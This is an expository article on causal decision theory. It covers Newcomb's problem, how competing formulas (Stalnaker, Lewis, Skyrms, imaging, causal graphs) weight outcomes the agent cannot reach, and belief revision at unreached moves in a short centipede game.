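# Causal decision theory and possibilities the agent cannot reach

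## Newcomb's problem and possibilities out of reach

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should pick the act that would have the best results, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a chooser and a predictor. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by how good the results are likely to be, given that the agent does it. The two theories agree about most everyday choices, since an act that makes a good result likely usually does so by helping to cause it. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not help cause.

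Anyone who applies either theory has to consider situations that will never happen. A driver choosing between two roads compares two journeys but makes only one, and this kind of comparison is uncontroversial. Decision theorists disagree, however, about whether a choice should be affected by possibilities that could not have happened, because a prediction, the past, the laws of nature or something the agent has already seen rules them out. Several of the best-known objections to CDT depend on whether it should.

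### Options, states and expected utility

Decision theorists usually describe a choice with a table. The rows are the agent's options, and the columns are states, which are ways the rest of the world might be. Each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. The agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it, and each state a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An option's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities in its row. Both theories advise choosing an option with the highest expected utility.

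The difficulty is in choosing the probabilities used to weight the utilities of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He mistakenly ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. Suppose passing is worth 100, studying costs 10, and he has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, compared with 0.4 × 100 = 40 for not studying.

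The weight on a state has to be its probability *if* the agent does the act, and EDT and CDT differ over how to read that "if". Evidential theorists use ordinary conditional probability, which is the agent's credence in the act and the state together, divided by the agent's credence in the act. Causal theorists use a probability that varies with the act only to the extent that the agent thinks the act influences the state. For the student, who thinks that studying works, the two readings give the same probabilities.

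### The two boxes

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. The figures here follow the version in Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*.

An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, knows that nothing they do today can influence yesterday's forecast, and is 99% confident that the forecast was right, whichever option they take. Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility.

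| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (opaque box only) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing (both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Given that the agent takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. Given that the agent takes both, it is 99% likely to be empty. With those weights the evidential values are:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
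- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, and by a huge margin.

If the million is there, taking both boxes brings in $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both brings in $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead either way, and the agent has no influence over whether the million is there. This is an argument from causal dominance. According to Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, it requires that the agent be certain of having no present influence over whether the million is there, and strictly prefer two-boxing both on the assumption that it is and on the assumption that it isn't. Elga considers it a core commitment of CDT that such an agent should take both boxes.

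A calculation of causal expected utility gives the same verdict. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Since the choice does not influence the contents, *p* goes into both rows:

- One box: *p* × 1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

If the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, the expected payoff is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. Changing *p* changes both totals by the same amount, so the gap stays at $1,000. This calculation uses the same table of outcomes as the evidential one and differs only in applying the same weights to both rows.

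Dominance reasoning is safe only when the agent does not influence the columns, a condition the student overlooked. Relabelling the columns of Newcomb's table as "the forecast was right" and "the forecast was wrong" also removes the dominance. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither is better in both columns. But the agent does influence whether the forecast was right, because the forecast is already fixed and the agent's choice makes it right or wrong. A causal theorist therefore has a reason to prefer the original columns, and that reason rests on a judgement about influence.

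### Why people disagree about the boxes

Some people find what Kment calls the Better-Informed Self Argument for two-boxing more persuasive than the dominance argument. If the agent could look inside the opaque box, they would want both boxes whatever they saw. An agent who knows what a better-informed version of themselves would choose seems to have good reason to make the same choice.

*Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), written in 1972, helped to start the causal tradition. It objects to EDT that one-boxing gives the agent better evidence about what is in the box but doesn't change the contents. A rational agent should bet that the million is missing after taking both boxes and that it is there after taking one, but choosing differently would have altered "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Stalnaker also saw that evidential and causal links can mix. A smoker might think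 it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that some inherited disposition makes people prone to both smoking and cancer. The statistics then combine a causal link with a merely evidential one, and only the causal link gives the smoker a reason to stop.

The case for taking one box is that one-boxers end up rich, averaging about $990,000 over many rounds of the game, while two-boxers average about $11,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists reply that this is an odd problem in which someone has arranged to reward irrationality. Nearly every one-boxer faced a full box and could have had another $1,000, while nearly every two-boxer faced an empty one, so no choice then available could have made them a millionaire. Causal theorists can grant that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, because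 the disposition influences the forecast. They still maintain that one-boxing is a mistake once the forecast has been made, and many people find that combination of views hard to accept.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious and that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

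Evidential and causal decision theorists also disagree in cases without an uncanny predictor. In one such case, two people who think alike are in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. One person's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other will cooperate, but has no effect on whether the other does. An evidential theorist therefore recommends cooperating, while a causal theorist recommends against it.

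### Using a possibility without influencing it

An agent takes at most one of the options, so comparing them always involves at least one situation that does not come about. A two-boxer who thinks "with one box I would have had $1,000 less" is relying on such a situation. CDT therefore can't be summed up as the view that only the real world matters.

CDT includes unrealised possibilities in its calculation, but this doesn't imply any influence between them and the real world. Causal theorists consider how an act affects what follows from it within a single possible course of events, and they use the other courses of events for comparison.

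David Lewis is a good test case because he gave CDT one of its standard formulations and also held an unusually extravagant view of possibilities. *David Lewis* (Bricker 2014) explains that Lewis thought other possible worlds exist just as this one does, and that whatever a person might have done but didn't, a counterpart of that person does in one of them. These worlds are cut off from one another in space, time and causation, so nobody in this world can affect a counterpart in another or be affected by one. Since even Lewis didn't need influence between possibilities, philosophers who take possible worlds to be abstract objects don't need it either.

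CDT requires a decision about which unrealised situation to imagine. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, considers someone who took both boxes, faced a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. The sentence "If you had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have $1,000,000" has a true reading, and so does "If you had one-boxed, the forecast would still have been two-boxing, and you would have nothing". Causal theorists need the reading on which the forecast stays the same, because it holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice influences. But that reading describes a situation in which a perfect predictor has made a wrong prediction.

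### What can put an outcome out of reach

With a 99% reliable predictor, every cell in Newcomb's table is open. An agent who takes both boxes leaves the one-boxing row unrealised, but nothing outside the agent's influence prevented one-boxing. The $1,001,000 cell is also open, though unlikely, because it requires the predictor to make a mistake, which happens in about one forecast in a hundred.

An unreachable outcome is a combination of act and state ruled out by facts the agent cannot influence. Elga uses "unreachable" for possibilities that some revised decision theories leave out when calculating expected utility. Several kinds of fact can make an outcome unreachable.

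- A perfect prediction. If the predictor cannot err, two-boxing never goes with a full box and one-boxing never goes with an empty one. Either act may still happen, and the box may still be full or empty, but two of the four combinations are gone.
- The past together with the laws of nature. Laws are deterministic if, given the full state of the world at one time, they fix its state at every other time. Yesterday's world and such laws leave room for only one of today's options, though the agent may have no idea which. In the standard account of "what would have happened", as McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, points out, a different choice would then mean a breach of the laws or a different distant past. The essay *Decision-making under determinism* explains why this is awkward: the agent controls neither the past nor the laws, and so has reason to hold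 both fixed.
- Foreknowledge. An agent might have trustworthy news of how things will turn out, from an oracle, say. Gallow notes that the main versions of CDT reliably coincide only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the agent has no "inadmissible evidence about the future", roughly, evidence that goes beyond what present chances support.
- An observation already made. Replace the opaque box with a glass one, and an agent who sees the million knows before choosing that the box is not empty.
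- A chance event that went the other way. Once a coin has landed tails, nothing the agent does will bring about the course of events in which it landed heads, even if somebody had planned to pay out on heads according to what the agent would do on tails.

CDT treats these cases differently. An agent who has seen the million or the tails ordinarily has no credence left in the empty box or in heads, so CDT gives those states no weight. With a perfect predictor, the agent is uncertain whether the box is full, and CDT gives "full" the same weight whether the agent takes one box or two. It therefore gives some weight to two-boxing with a full box, which cannot happen. Uncertainty about a deterministic past has a similar effect. Foreknowledge is harder to classify, because the agent may foresee an event that the act would influence.

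Philosophers disagree about which of these possibilities should get weight. Some critics think CDT counts too many. Kment calls it wishful thinking to dwell on worlds that conflict with facts agents accept as beyond their influence. Solomon (2019), in *Causal decision theory’s predetermination problem*, argues that the reasoning behind two-boxing puts positive weight on inconsistent pairs of act and state. Because such pairs have no sensible utility, Solomon concludes, expected utility is undefined whenever the agent's choice might be predetermined. Others think CDT counts too few possibilities, because an agent who stops caring about a possibility once an observation or a coin toss has ruled it out may act against a plan that looked best beforehand.

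Removing the impossible cells from the decision table creates a problem for causal decision theory. All the weight in the one-boxing row must then go to the full box, and all the weight in the two-boxing row to the empty one. The weights again depend on the act even though the act has no influence on the box, which was the causal theorist's original objection to evidential decision theory (EDT).

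## How causal decision theory defines what an act would bring about

Causal theorists have several formulas for the expected utility of an act. The formulas all give the same numbers in the ordinary Newcomb problem but give different numbers in stranger cases, including some in which the agent is certain that a particular act and a particular state will not occur together.

To compare the formulas, suppose the agent facing the two boxes thinks they are 80% likely to take both, and trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time whichever option they take. The agent then has a credence in each of four possible worlds, or complete ways for things to go.

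| World | Credence |
|---|---|
| Takes one box, opaque box full | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 |
| Takes one box, opaque box empty | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |
| Takes both boxes, opaque box full | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 |
| Takes both boxes, opaque box empty | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 |

The agent's credence that the box is full is 0.198 + 0.008 = 0.206, and their credence that it is empty is 0.794.

### Nearest worlds

Stalnaker's proposal, in his letter to Lewis, was to weight states by the probabilities of counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if the agent did A, S would hold", whether or not the agent does A. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal. They start from the ordinary thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. In the notation of the Stanford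 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lightly adapted, the formula is:

EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A & S)

A is an option and S is a state. P is the agent's credence, A □→ S is the counterfactual "if the agent did A, S would hold", and u(A & S) is the utility of doing A in state S. Σ means the sum of the products over all the states.

On Stalnaker's account, A □→ S is true if S holds in the nearest world where the agent does A. The nearest world is the one most similar to the actual world, apart from whatever has to change for the agent to do A. Lewis also explains counterfactuals by similarity in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, and uses an example to show why some things have to change. Tom lies in wait for a man in 1921 but fails to kill him, and the man lives until 1934. Supposing that Tom killed him while keeping the rest of the story, including the failure, gives a contradiction. Lewis's advice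 is to make the supposition and "hold all else as close to fixed as you consistently can".

In Newcomb's problem the predictor made the forecast yesterday. Causal theorists therefore take the nearest world with a different choice to be one with the same forecast and the same contents in the box. The agent's credence that the box would be full if they took one box is then simply their credence that it is full, and likewise for taking both:

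- One box: 0.206 × 1,000,000 + 0.794 × 0 = 206,000
- Two boxes: 0.206 × 1,001,000 + 0.794 × 1,000 = 207,000

Someone could measure similarity differently. A world in which an excellent predictor gets the forecast right might seem more like ours than one in which it gets the forecast wrong, even if yesterday's forecast has to be different. Reasoning that the past would have been different if the present act were different is called backtracking. An agent who backtracks has a credence of about 0.99 that the box would be full if they took one box, and about 0.01 that it would be full if they took both. With those weights, Stalnaker's formula gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, the same figures as EDT. So a formula containing counterfactuals isn't automatically causal, and CDT needs counterfactuals that don't backtrack to get two-boxing.

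Causal decision theorists define what an act would bring about in different ways. According to Gallow, Lewis used ordinary English counterfactuals on their standard reading. Brian Skyrms, another founder of the theory, thought such sentences too ambiguous and instead stipulated that the relevant counterfactuals hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. This stipulation removes the ambiguity, but to apply it one must already know what the choice influences.

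Holding the past fixed also creates a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. A different act would then require what Lewis called a miracle, a slight violation of the actual laws. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow looks for an account that requires neither a miracle nor a different past.

### When nothing settles what would happen

Stalnaker's formula assumes that, for each option, there is a fact about which state would hold if the agent took it. Gallow shows what goes wrong without such a fact, using a terrible bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land, so that "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. Your credence in each should then be zero. The formula multiplies both losses by zero and gives the bet an expected utility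 of zero, the same as keeping your money.

Lewis avoided this by moving the uncertainty into chances. There may be no fact about how the coin would land, but there is a fact about its chance of landing heads. Lewis's states are dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete statement of how everything the agent cares about depends, and does not depend, on the present act. His formula is:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

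K is a dependency hypothesis, and u(A & K) is the utility of doing A if K is true. For the coin, one hypothesis is enough: taking the bet would bring a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100, and refusing would cost nothing. The bet then has an expected utility of −99.5, as it should. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses:

- The box is full. Taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,001,000. Credence 0.206.
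- The box is empty. Taking one box would bring nothing and taking both would bring $1,000. Credence 0.794.

The totals are again 206,000 and 207,000. Lewis's weights, P(K), aren't conditional on the act, so they are the same in both rows of the decision table. K already includes any effect of the act.

Skyrms arrived at a similar formula without starting from counterfactuals. His K is a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and C is a specification of factors the agent may influence:

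EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K & A) × u(C & K & A)]

The inner sum measures how good the act would be against one fixed background. The vertical bar means "given", so P(C | K & A) is the agent's credence in C given that background and that act. The outer sum averages over the backgrounds. If the student from the exam example is unsure only about the result, there is just one background, and the inner sum for studying is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box and the choice together fix the payout, so only the outer sum averages over different possibilities. Skyrms's formula also gives 206,000 and 207,000.

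The formulas also agree in a wider range of cases. Given some assumptions about how to describe outcomes, Gallow proves that Lewis's formula reduces to Stalnaker's if, for each act, one state would have a chance of 1. Skyrms's backgrounds may be more detailed than Lewis's hypotheses, but the extra detail makes no difference if both fix the chances given the act and the agent has no evidence about the future beyond those chances. Armendt compares these theories and one by Howard Sobel, and calls them alike in spirit but considers the remaining differences philosophically significant.

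### Why the choice of states matters

Lewis's formula gives the causal answer only if the states are suitable. Here is Newcomb's problem with the columns relabelled to show whether the forecast was right.

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The agent's credence that the forecast was right is 0.99. If we treat the two columns as dependency hypotheses and use that credence in both rows, we get:

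- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

These are the evidential values, even though both rows use the same weights, as CDT seems to require. The columns are wrong because "the forecast was right" is not a dependency hypothesis. The choice influences whether it is true, and it does not specify how the payouts depend on the act.

Stalnaker's formula can handle these columns. If the agent took one box, the forecast would be right exactly when it was a forecast of one-boxing, so P(one box □→ right) is 0.206. Likewise, P(two boxes □→ right) is 0.794. With these weights the values are again 206,000 and 207,000. Stalnaker puts the causal information in the weights, while Lewis and Skyrms put it in the states. Lewis's weights are simpler, but using them requires first deciding what counts as a state.

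Lewis also required each state, or dependency hypothesis, to be compatible with every option, since it describes the agent's influence and leaves open how the agent will use it. "The forecast was for one-boxing, and it was right" fails this condition because nobody can take both boxes in a world where that is true.

### Imaging

Sobel and James Joyce stated the theory in terms of how an agent's credences change when the agent supposes that they do an act A. A rule for supposition turns the agent's ordinary credences into the ones used to evaluate A. EDT uses conditioning, which drops every world where the agent doesn't do A and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. Sobel and Joyce use imaging, which moves the probability of each world to the nearest world where the agent does A.

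Applied to taking both boxes, the two rules give different results.

| World | Credence | Conditioned on two-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.198 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.206 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.792 | 0.99 | 0.794 |

Conditioning divides 0.008 by 0.8 to get 0.01. Imaging moves the 0.198 from the world where the agent takes one box and the box is full to the world where they take both and the box is still full. That world already had 0.008, so it now has 0.206, which leaves the agent's overall credence that the box is full unchanged.

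If several worlds are equally good candidates, or the act has chancy results, imaging can divide a world's probability among them. The general formula has two steps:

Pᴬ(w) = Σ P(v) × wouldᴬ(v, w)

EU(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) × V(w)

The first sum runs over all worlds v, and wouldᴬ(v, w) is the share of v's probability that moves to w when the agent supposes A. Pᴬ(w) is the probability of w after all these moves, and V(w) is how much the agent values w. *Decision and foreknowledge* writes both steps as one matrix product, a row of credences times a table of "would" values times a column of desirabilities. For two-boxing, the product is 0.206 × 1,001,000 + 0.794 × 1,000 = 207,000.

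Joyce preferred imaging to Lewis's formula because he thought even chances can be unsettled. If someone had one more child than they actually will, what would be the chance that she became a dentist? Joyce thinks there is no answer, because nothing in the actual facts makes one figure correct. As Gallow reports it, Joyce requires only that the imaged probability of an event be no lower than the agent's expectation of its chance, and no higher than one minus their expectation of the chance that it fails to happen. Where the chance has no definite value, as with the dentist, those limits are 0 and 1, so they exclude nothing.

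Conditioning and imaging both fit the pattern that Elga calls suppositional decision theory, on which an option's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it.

### Intervening on a causal graph

Computer scientists and statisticians draw much the same distinction using causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's character to both the forecast and the choice, and from the forecast and the choice to the payout. No arrow runs from the choice to the forecast.

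Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, represents an action by adding an extra cause to one of the variables. While this extra cause is idle, the variable depends on its usual causes. When the agent acts, the extra cause sets the variable to a value, and the usual causes no longer affect it. The action can affect only variables downstream of it in the causal graph.

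Pearl's example is wet ground during a drought. A person who finds the ground wet may learn something about what made it wet, whereas a person who has just watered it learns nothing about its usual causes. Pearl identifies this difference with the difference between conditioning and imaging. A formula for CDT in these terms would be:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × u(A & S)

The expression do(A) means that the agent sets the act to A independently of its usual causes. No arrow runs from the choice to the forecast, so P(full | do(one box)) and P(full | do(two boxes)) are both 0.206, and the values are again 206,000 for one-boxing and 207,000 for two-boxing. In Stalnaker's formula, the ban on backtracking kept the two probabilities equal.

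A graph shows only which variables affect which. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds an equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its causes and a random term for everything the model leaves out. For Newcomb's problem the payout equation is:

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if they take one. Y is 1 if the predictor forecast two-boxing and 0 if it forecast one-boxing. The usual prizes are x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000. Intervening on the choice means deleting the equation that normally determines A and replacing A with a fixed number in the other equations. The payout would then be z(1 − Y) with one box and x + z(1 − Y) with two. The prediction Y is the same in both expressions, so two-boxing pays x, or $1,000, more.

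Sjölander defines the two standard theories by the quantity each has the agent maximise:

- EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U | A = a; m)
- CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U(a); m)

E is an expected value, and m is the agent's model of the situation, which may be wrong. U(a) is the payout that would result if an intervention set the act to a. EDT uses the average payout among people who do a. On this model, an EDT agent takes one box if the probability of a two-boxing forecast is more than x/z (here 0.001) higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing. A predictor who is right 50.1% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers would meet this condition.

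Sjölander reads both expectations as averages over a population of agents, and proposes a "personal decision theory" that replaces the average with the agent's own case:

- Personal decision theory: choose the act a that maximises E(U(a, ε) | ε; m)

The symbol ε stands for all the background factors that make the agent who they are. Including ε matters when an act helps some people and harms others. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% better off not smoking, and each person scores 1 for their better result and 0 for their worse one. If everyone had correct models and followed CDT in Sjölander's sense, everyone would smoke and the average score would be 0.6. If they instead followed personal decision theory, each would do what suits them and the average would be 1.

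Sjölander suspects that some philosophers meant something like this by CDT all along, though he found no clear statement of it. Lewis's formula seems closer to the personal version than to the population average, because P is one agent's credence and reflects whatever that agent knows about themselves. A smoker who knew that smoking suited them would not use the average for everyone else. The two theories agree about Newcomb's problem, since an extra $1,000 is an improvement for every agent once the forecast is fixed.

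Sjölander also evaluates whole theories, by imagining a policymaker who can decide which one the population follows. This intervention changes how people decide before the predictor examines them, so it may change the forecasts. By this measure, CDT does better than EDT only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than x/z. With the usual prizes, EDT does better if the rise is more than a tenth of a percentage point. So CDT can recommend the act that pays more under an intervention on the act, even though people would earn more if the policymaker had them follow EDT.

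### Causes or counterfactuals

Most of these formulas contain counterfactuals, but none contains the word "cause". Philosophers have argued about whether "causal decision theory" is the right name and whether it hides a difference in content.

Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that an agent should evaluate an act by which outcomes would be likely if they performed it, and that this view is distinct from CDT and better. The argument relies on cases where what an act causes differs from what depends counterfactually on it. In one of them, which Gallow retells, you want a window broken and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window. Throwing would cause the result you want, but the window will break even if you don't throw, and throwing takes effort. If CDT means choosing acts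 that cause good results, it seems to favour throwing.

Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT advises against throwing, but objects that this advice doesn't fit the idea the theory is supposed to express. Gallow replies by distinguishing two causal relations. Your throw would cause the breaking, and you could fairly be blamed for it. But *whether* you throw has no influence on *whether* the window breaks, so the breaking isn't under your control. Gallow argues that CDT concerns the second relation. Christopher Hitchcock had reached the same conclusion in 2013, arguing that the relation in the theory's formulas is what Lewis called causal dependence, not the relation between a particular event and its effects. Gallow concedes that CDT's founders sometimes used misleading slogans, as when Skyrms wrote of evaluating actions by their "causal consequences".

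In another of Hedden's cases, the agent values an act for its own sake. You can go for a walk before dinner or stay at home. You like walking, and you would rather have cake than jello, but dinner is already made. Going for a walk doesn't cause itself, so a theory that counted only the act's effects would leave out the pleasure of the walk. Lewis's formula includes it because it assigns utility to the act and the state together. Gallow supposes that cake and jello are equally likely, and that a walk with cake is worth 4, a walk with jello 2, staying in with cake 2 and staying in with jello 0. Walking then has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, and staying at home has ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

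Hedden's remaining cases concern deterministic laws. The disagreement about these cases is partly over whether a proposition that rules out one of the options can be a dependency hypothesis. Lewis's condition on states forbids this.

Gallow seems to be right about the window and the walk, since the actual formulas already give the answers Hedden wants. One disagreement remains, over Lewis's formula, which depends on facts about what the chances of an act's outcomes would have been. Hedden doubts that there are such facts if there is sometimes no fact about which outcome an act would have, and would use imaging instead. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, has the same doubt, so the dispute is within the theory as much as about its name. Gallow adds that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce had a diplomatic reason for preferring "causal", since they wanted to include people who analyse influence without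 using counterfactuals.

### How impossible combinations get weight

Now suppose the agent is certain that the predictor never errs, and still thinks it 80% likely that they will take both boxes. Their credence is 0.2 that they will take only the opaque box and find it full, and 0.8 that they will take both boxes and find the opaque one empty. They give the other two worlds in the table a credence of zero.

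EDT weights a state by P(S | A), its probability given the act, which is zero for any combination the agent has excluded. CDT with Lewis's weights uses P(S), which doesn't depend on the act. The agent's credence that the box is full is 0.2, and that figure goes into both rows:

- One box: 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200,000
- Two boxes: 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 201,000

Of the 201,000 for taking both boxes, 200,200 comes from two-boxing with a full box, which the agent is certain will not happen. In the one-boxing row, most of the probability is on one-boxing with an empty box, which the agent is equally certain will not happen. These unreachable outcomes enter the calculation because CDT uses P(S) instead of P(S | A), which also lets it hold the contents of the box fixed.

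These sums take the utilities straight from the payoff table. Lewis's full theory also defines the value of an act and a hypothesis together, as an average over the worlds where both hold:

u(A & K) = Σ P(w | A & K) × V(w)

If the agent's credence in A & K is zero, P(w | A & K) is undefined, since calculating it means dividing by zero. Skyrms's formula has the same problem, because it contains P(C | K & A). The problem arises even with an imperfect predictor if the agent is certain of taking both boxes, and so gives zero credence to every combination that includes taking only one.

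Lewis knew about the problem and wrote that his rule "falls silent" in such cases. He didn't think a rational agent would ever meet one, because "Nothing should ever be held as certain as all that". However strong the evidence against a combination, the agent should keep some tiny credence in it, so the rule never has to divide by zero.

But a combination can have a tiny credence and still have a large influence. Suppose the agent gives one chance in a billion to taking both boxes and finding the million. That combination is certain to pay $1,001,000, so its value is 1,001,000. Lewis's formula multiplies that value by the credence that the box is full, which is still about 0.2. The one in a billion cancels out, and the total for taking both boxes stays at about 201,000.

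The other three formulas give 201,000 even when the agent has exactly zero credence in taking both boxes and finding the million, while Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas, read strictly, give no number. Stalnaker's uses the credence that the box would be full if the agent took both, which is 0.2. Imaging moves that 0.2 to the world where the agent takes both boxes and finds the million. It can use that world's value even though the agent gave the world no credence beforehand, because V(w) is the value of the world itself. In the structural equations, the payout for two-boxing is x + z(1 − Y) whether or not anyone ever two-boxes with Y equal to 0.

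A contradictory combination of act and state, such as two-boxing when "the forecast was for one-boxing, and it was right", has no value to put into any formula, because no world contains it. Arguments from dominance also fail for such a pair, because an outcome without a value can't be better than another. Imaging avoids the problem because it does not hold the state fixed. From a world where the predictor correctly forecast one-boxing, it moves to the nearest two-boxing world, where the forecast was the same but wrong. Two-boxing with a full box isn't contradictory, even if the agent is certain it will not happen, so a causal theorist can still say that it would be worth $1,000 more than one-boxing with a full box.

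## Moves in a game that are never reached

Some possibilities never come about, even though nothing outside the agent's influence prevents them. Turn-based games contain many of these, because a sensible first move may end the game before the other players can act. Whether that move was sensible can still depend on what they would have done.

### A game that ends at once

Ann and Bob play a game with at most three moves. Ann goes first and can stop or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop or continue. If he continues too, Ann chooses once more between stopping and continuing, and the game ends either way. Both players know the rules and the payoffs, which are in units of utility.

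| Course of play | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 1 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Ann continues, Bob continues, Ann stops | 4 | 3 |
| Ann continues, Bob continues, Ann continues | 3 | 6 |

This is a short version of the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal devised in the early 1980s. The payoffs are those in a paper by Aumann (1998), *On the Centipede Game*. Ann can work out what to do by starting from the end:

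- At her last move, Ann would get 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she would stop.
- Bob, foreseeing this, would expect 3 from continuing. He would get 4 by stopping, so he would stop.
- Ann, foreseeing that, expects 1 from continuing. She gets 2 by stopping, so she stops at once.

Game theorists call this method backward induction. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents it as an algorithm. The algorithm picks a decision whose options all end the game, chooses the option with the highest payoff for the player making that decision, replaces the decision with that outcome, and repeats until no decisions remain. If no player is indifferent between two outcomes, the algorithm gives only one plan for each player. Neither player could then gain by changing only their own plan in any part of the game, including the parts that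 play never reaches.

The result can look perverse, since Ann and Bob would both do better at either outcome that can follow her last move than they do when she stops at once. Longer games make the loss bigger. In the tutorial's six-move version, the first player stops immediately and the players get 1 and 0, but they would have gotten 6 and 5 if they had continued to the end.

### What Bob would think if Ann continued

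Bob's reason for stopping is that he expects Ann to stop at her last move. But he would get to act on that expectation only after seeing her continue when he thought she would stop. Let *q* be the credence he would then have that she will continue again. His options would be worth:

- Stop: 4
- Continue: (1 − *q*) × 3 + *q* × 6 = 3 + 3*q*

If *q* is more than one in three, Bob does better by continuing. Ann could then continue at the start, stop at her last move and collect 4, twice what she gets by stopping at once. So whether Ann is right to stop at once depends on how Bob would have interpreted her move if she had continued.

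If Bob was certain that Ann would stop, *q* is conditional on an event to which he gave zero credence, so his original credences leave *q* undefined. He needs some policy for revising his beliefs when something he had ruled out happens. In Stalnaker (1998), *Belief revision in games*, the rationality of a choice depends on such policies as well as on the players' beliefs.

Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, represents a policy as a ranking of possible worlds. A player believes that the actual world is among the top-ranked ones. If the player learns something that excludes all of those, they fall back on the highest-ranked worlds that remain. Three worlds are enough for Bob:

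- World *x*: Ann stops at once.
- World *y*: Ann continues, and would stop at her last move.
- World *z*: Ann continues, and would continue again.

Suppose Bob ranks *x* first, so he is sure that Ann will stop. If he ranks *y* above *z* and sees her continue, he would believe that he was in *y*, so *q* would be zero and he would stop. If he ranks *z* above *y*, *q* would be one and he would continue. Before the game, Bob has the same beliefs about Ann's moves in both cases, but Ann should stop at once in one case and continue in the other.

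There are arguments for both rankings. Bob might take Ann's surprising move as a sign that she chooses carelessly, which would make her more likely to be careless at her last move too. Or he might look for a sensible plan behind it. Continuing makes sense for Ann if she thinks Bob has a better than one-in-three chance of continuing, since she could then stop at her last move and take 4. On that interpretation, she has misjudged Bob but is perfectly rational, so he should expect her to stop at her last move.

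In game theory, forward induction means looking for a sensible plan that would explain a surprising move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) interpret it as a set of assumptions about how players revise their beliefs, and give conditions under which players reach the backward induction outcome. The two kinds of reasoning need not conflict. In this game, if Bob assumes that Ann had a good reason to continue, he will stop, as backward induction predicts.

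### Causal and epistemic conditionals

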